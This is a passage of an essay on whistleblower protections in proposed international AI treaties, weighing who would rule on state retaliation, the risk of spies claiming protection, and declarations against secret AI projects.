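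Protecting relatives is therefore essential, but it is also the hardest promise to keep. Another government can give them visas, but it cannot make their own country let them leave. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised to pardon him, and gunmen killed him and several of his relatives within days. Where possible, the treaty body should help a whistleblower's family leave before acting on the report. That could delay an inspection by weeks, which may be too long if a dangerous training run is under way.

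### Who would decide that a state had retaliated

The MIRI draft makes mistreating a whistleblower a breach of the treaty. Any member could raise a concern that this had happened, and the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If that didn't resolve the matter, it would go to the Executive Council. The draft doesn't exclude an accused member from the decision, so under the council's consensus rule the United States or China could block a finding that it had imprisoned someone for reporting its own violation.

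In the version of the treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Article III would create a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority vote. No single government could block a finding by the council, though an accused power could still pressure its allies. The council could also refer a case to the UN Security Council, where the United States or China could veto sanctions.

Retaliation would be hard to prove whichever body decided the case. A government could charge an engineer with tax fraud, or it could hold the trial in secret, as Israel did with Vanunu. The treaty body also could not accuse a government of punishing someone for a report without confirming that the person had made one. If the government only suspected the engineer, that confirmation could make the engineer's situation worse.

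A better procedure would give the decision to an independent panel with no members from the accused state. The prisoner, or a relative if the prisoner could not communicate, would choose whether to start a case. The government would have to say within five days where it was holding the prisoner, let a panel member visit, and admit an observer to any trial. If it refused, the panel could presume retaliation, much as a court does when the burden of proof is reversed. The panel could not force the prisoner's release, but it could publish its finding without the accused government's approval.

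### Whistleblower or spy

Governments would have serious reasons to reject such a clause. Because the MIRI draft protects reports to rival governments, an intelligence service could recruit a researcher as a spy, collect military secrets for years and then have the researcher report one treaty violation to gain protection. An honest engineer might also hand over documents that revealed lawful defence work along with the illegal project, and a government could easily call that engineer a spy too.

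Rotblat answered that people owe more loyalty to mankind than to their nation, and that every treaty limits sovereignty anyway. That may persuade some scientists, but a security ministry is unlikely to accept it. A ministry would be more likely to accept a clause that protected only reports to the treaty body, and only the information needed to show a violation. The state could still prosecute someone who sold other secrets, provided the panel could observe the trial. The narrower clause would also drop the MIRI draft's protection for reports made directly to rival governments, which is the feature that looks most like an invitation to spy.

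Scher proposes an easier step that leaders could take without waiting for agreement on such a clause: publicly declare that joining a secret AI project is a serious offence even under orders, and encourage their staff to report one. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to tell him about any activities outside the agency's legal charter, and their responses filled almost 700 pages. That order worked because Schlesinger wanted to know. If a president or party leader had approved the secret project, the same declaration would be false, though it might still make some of the project's staff doubt that their orders were lawful.
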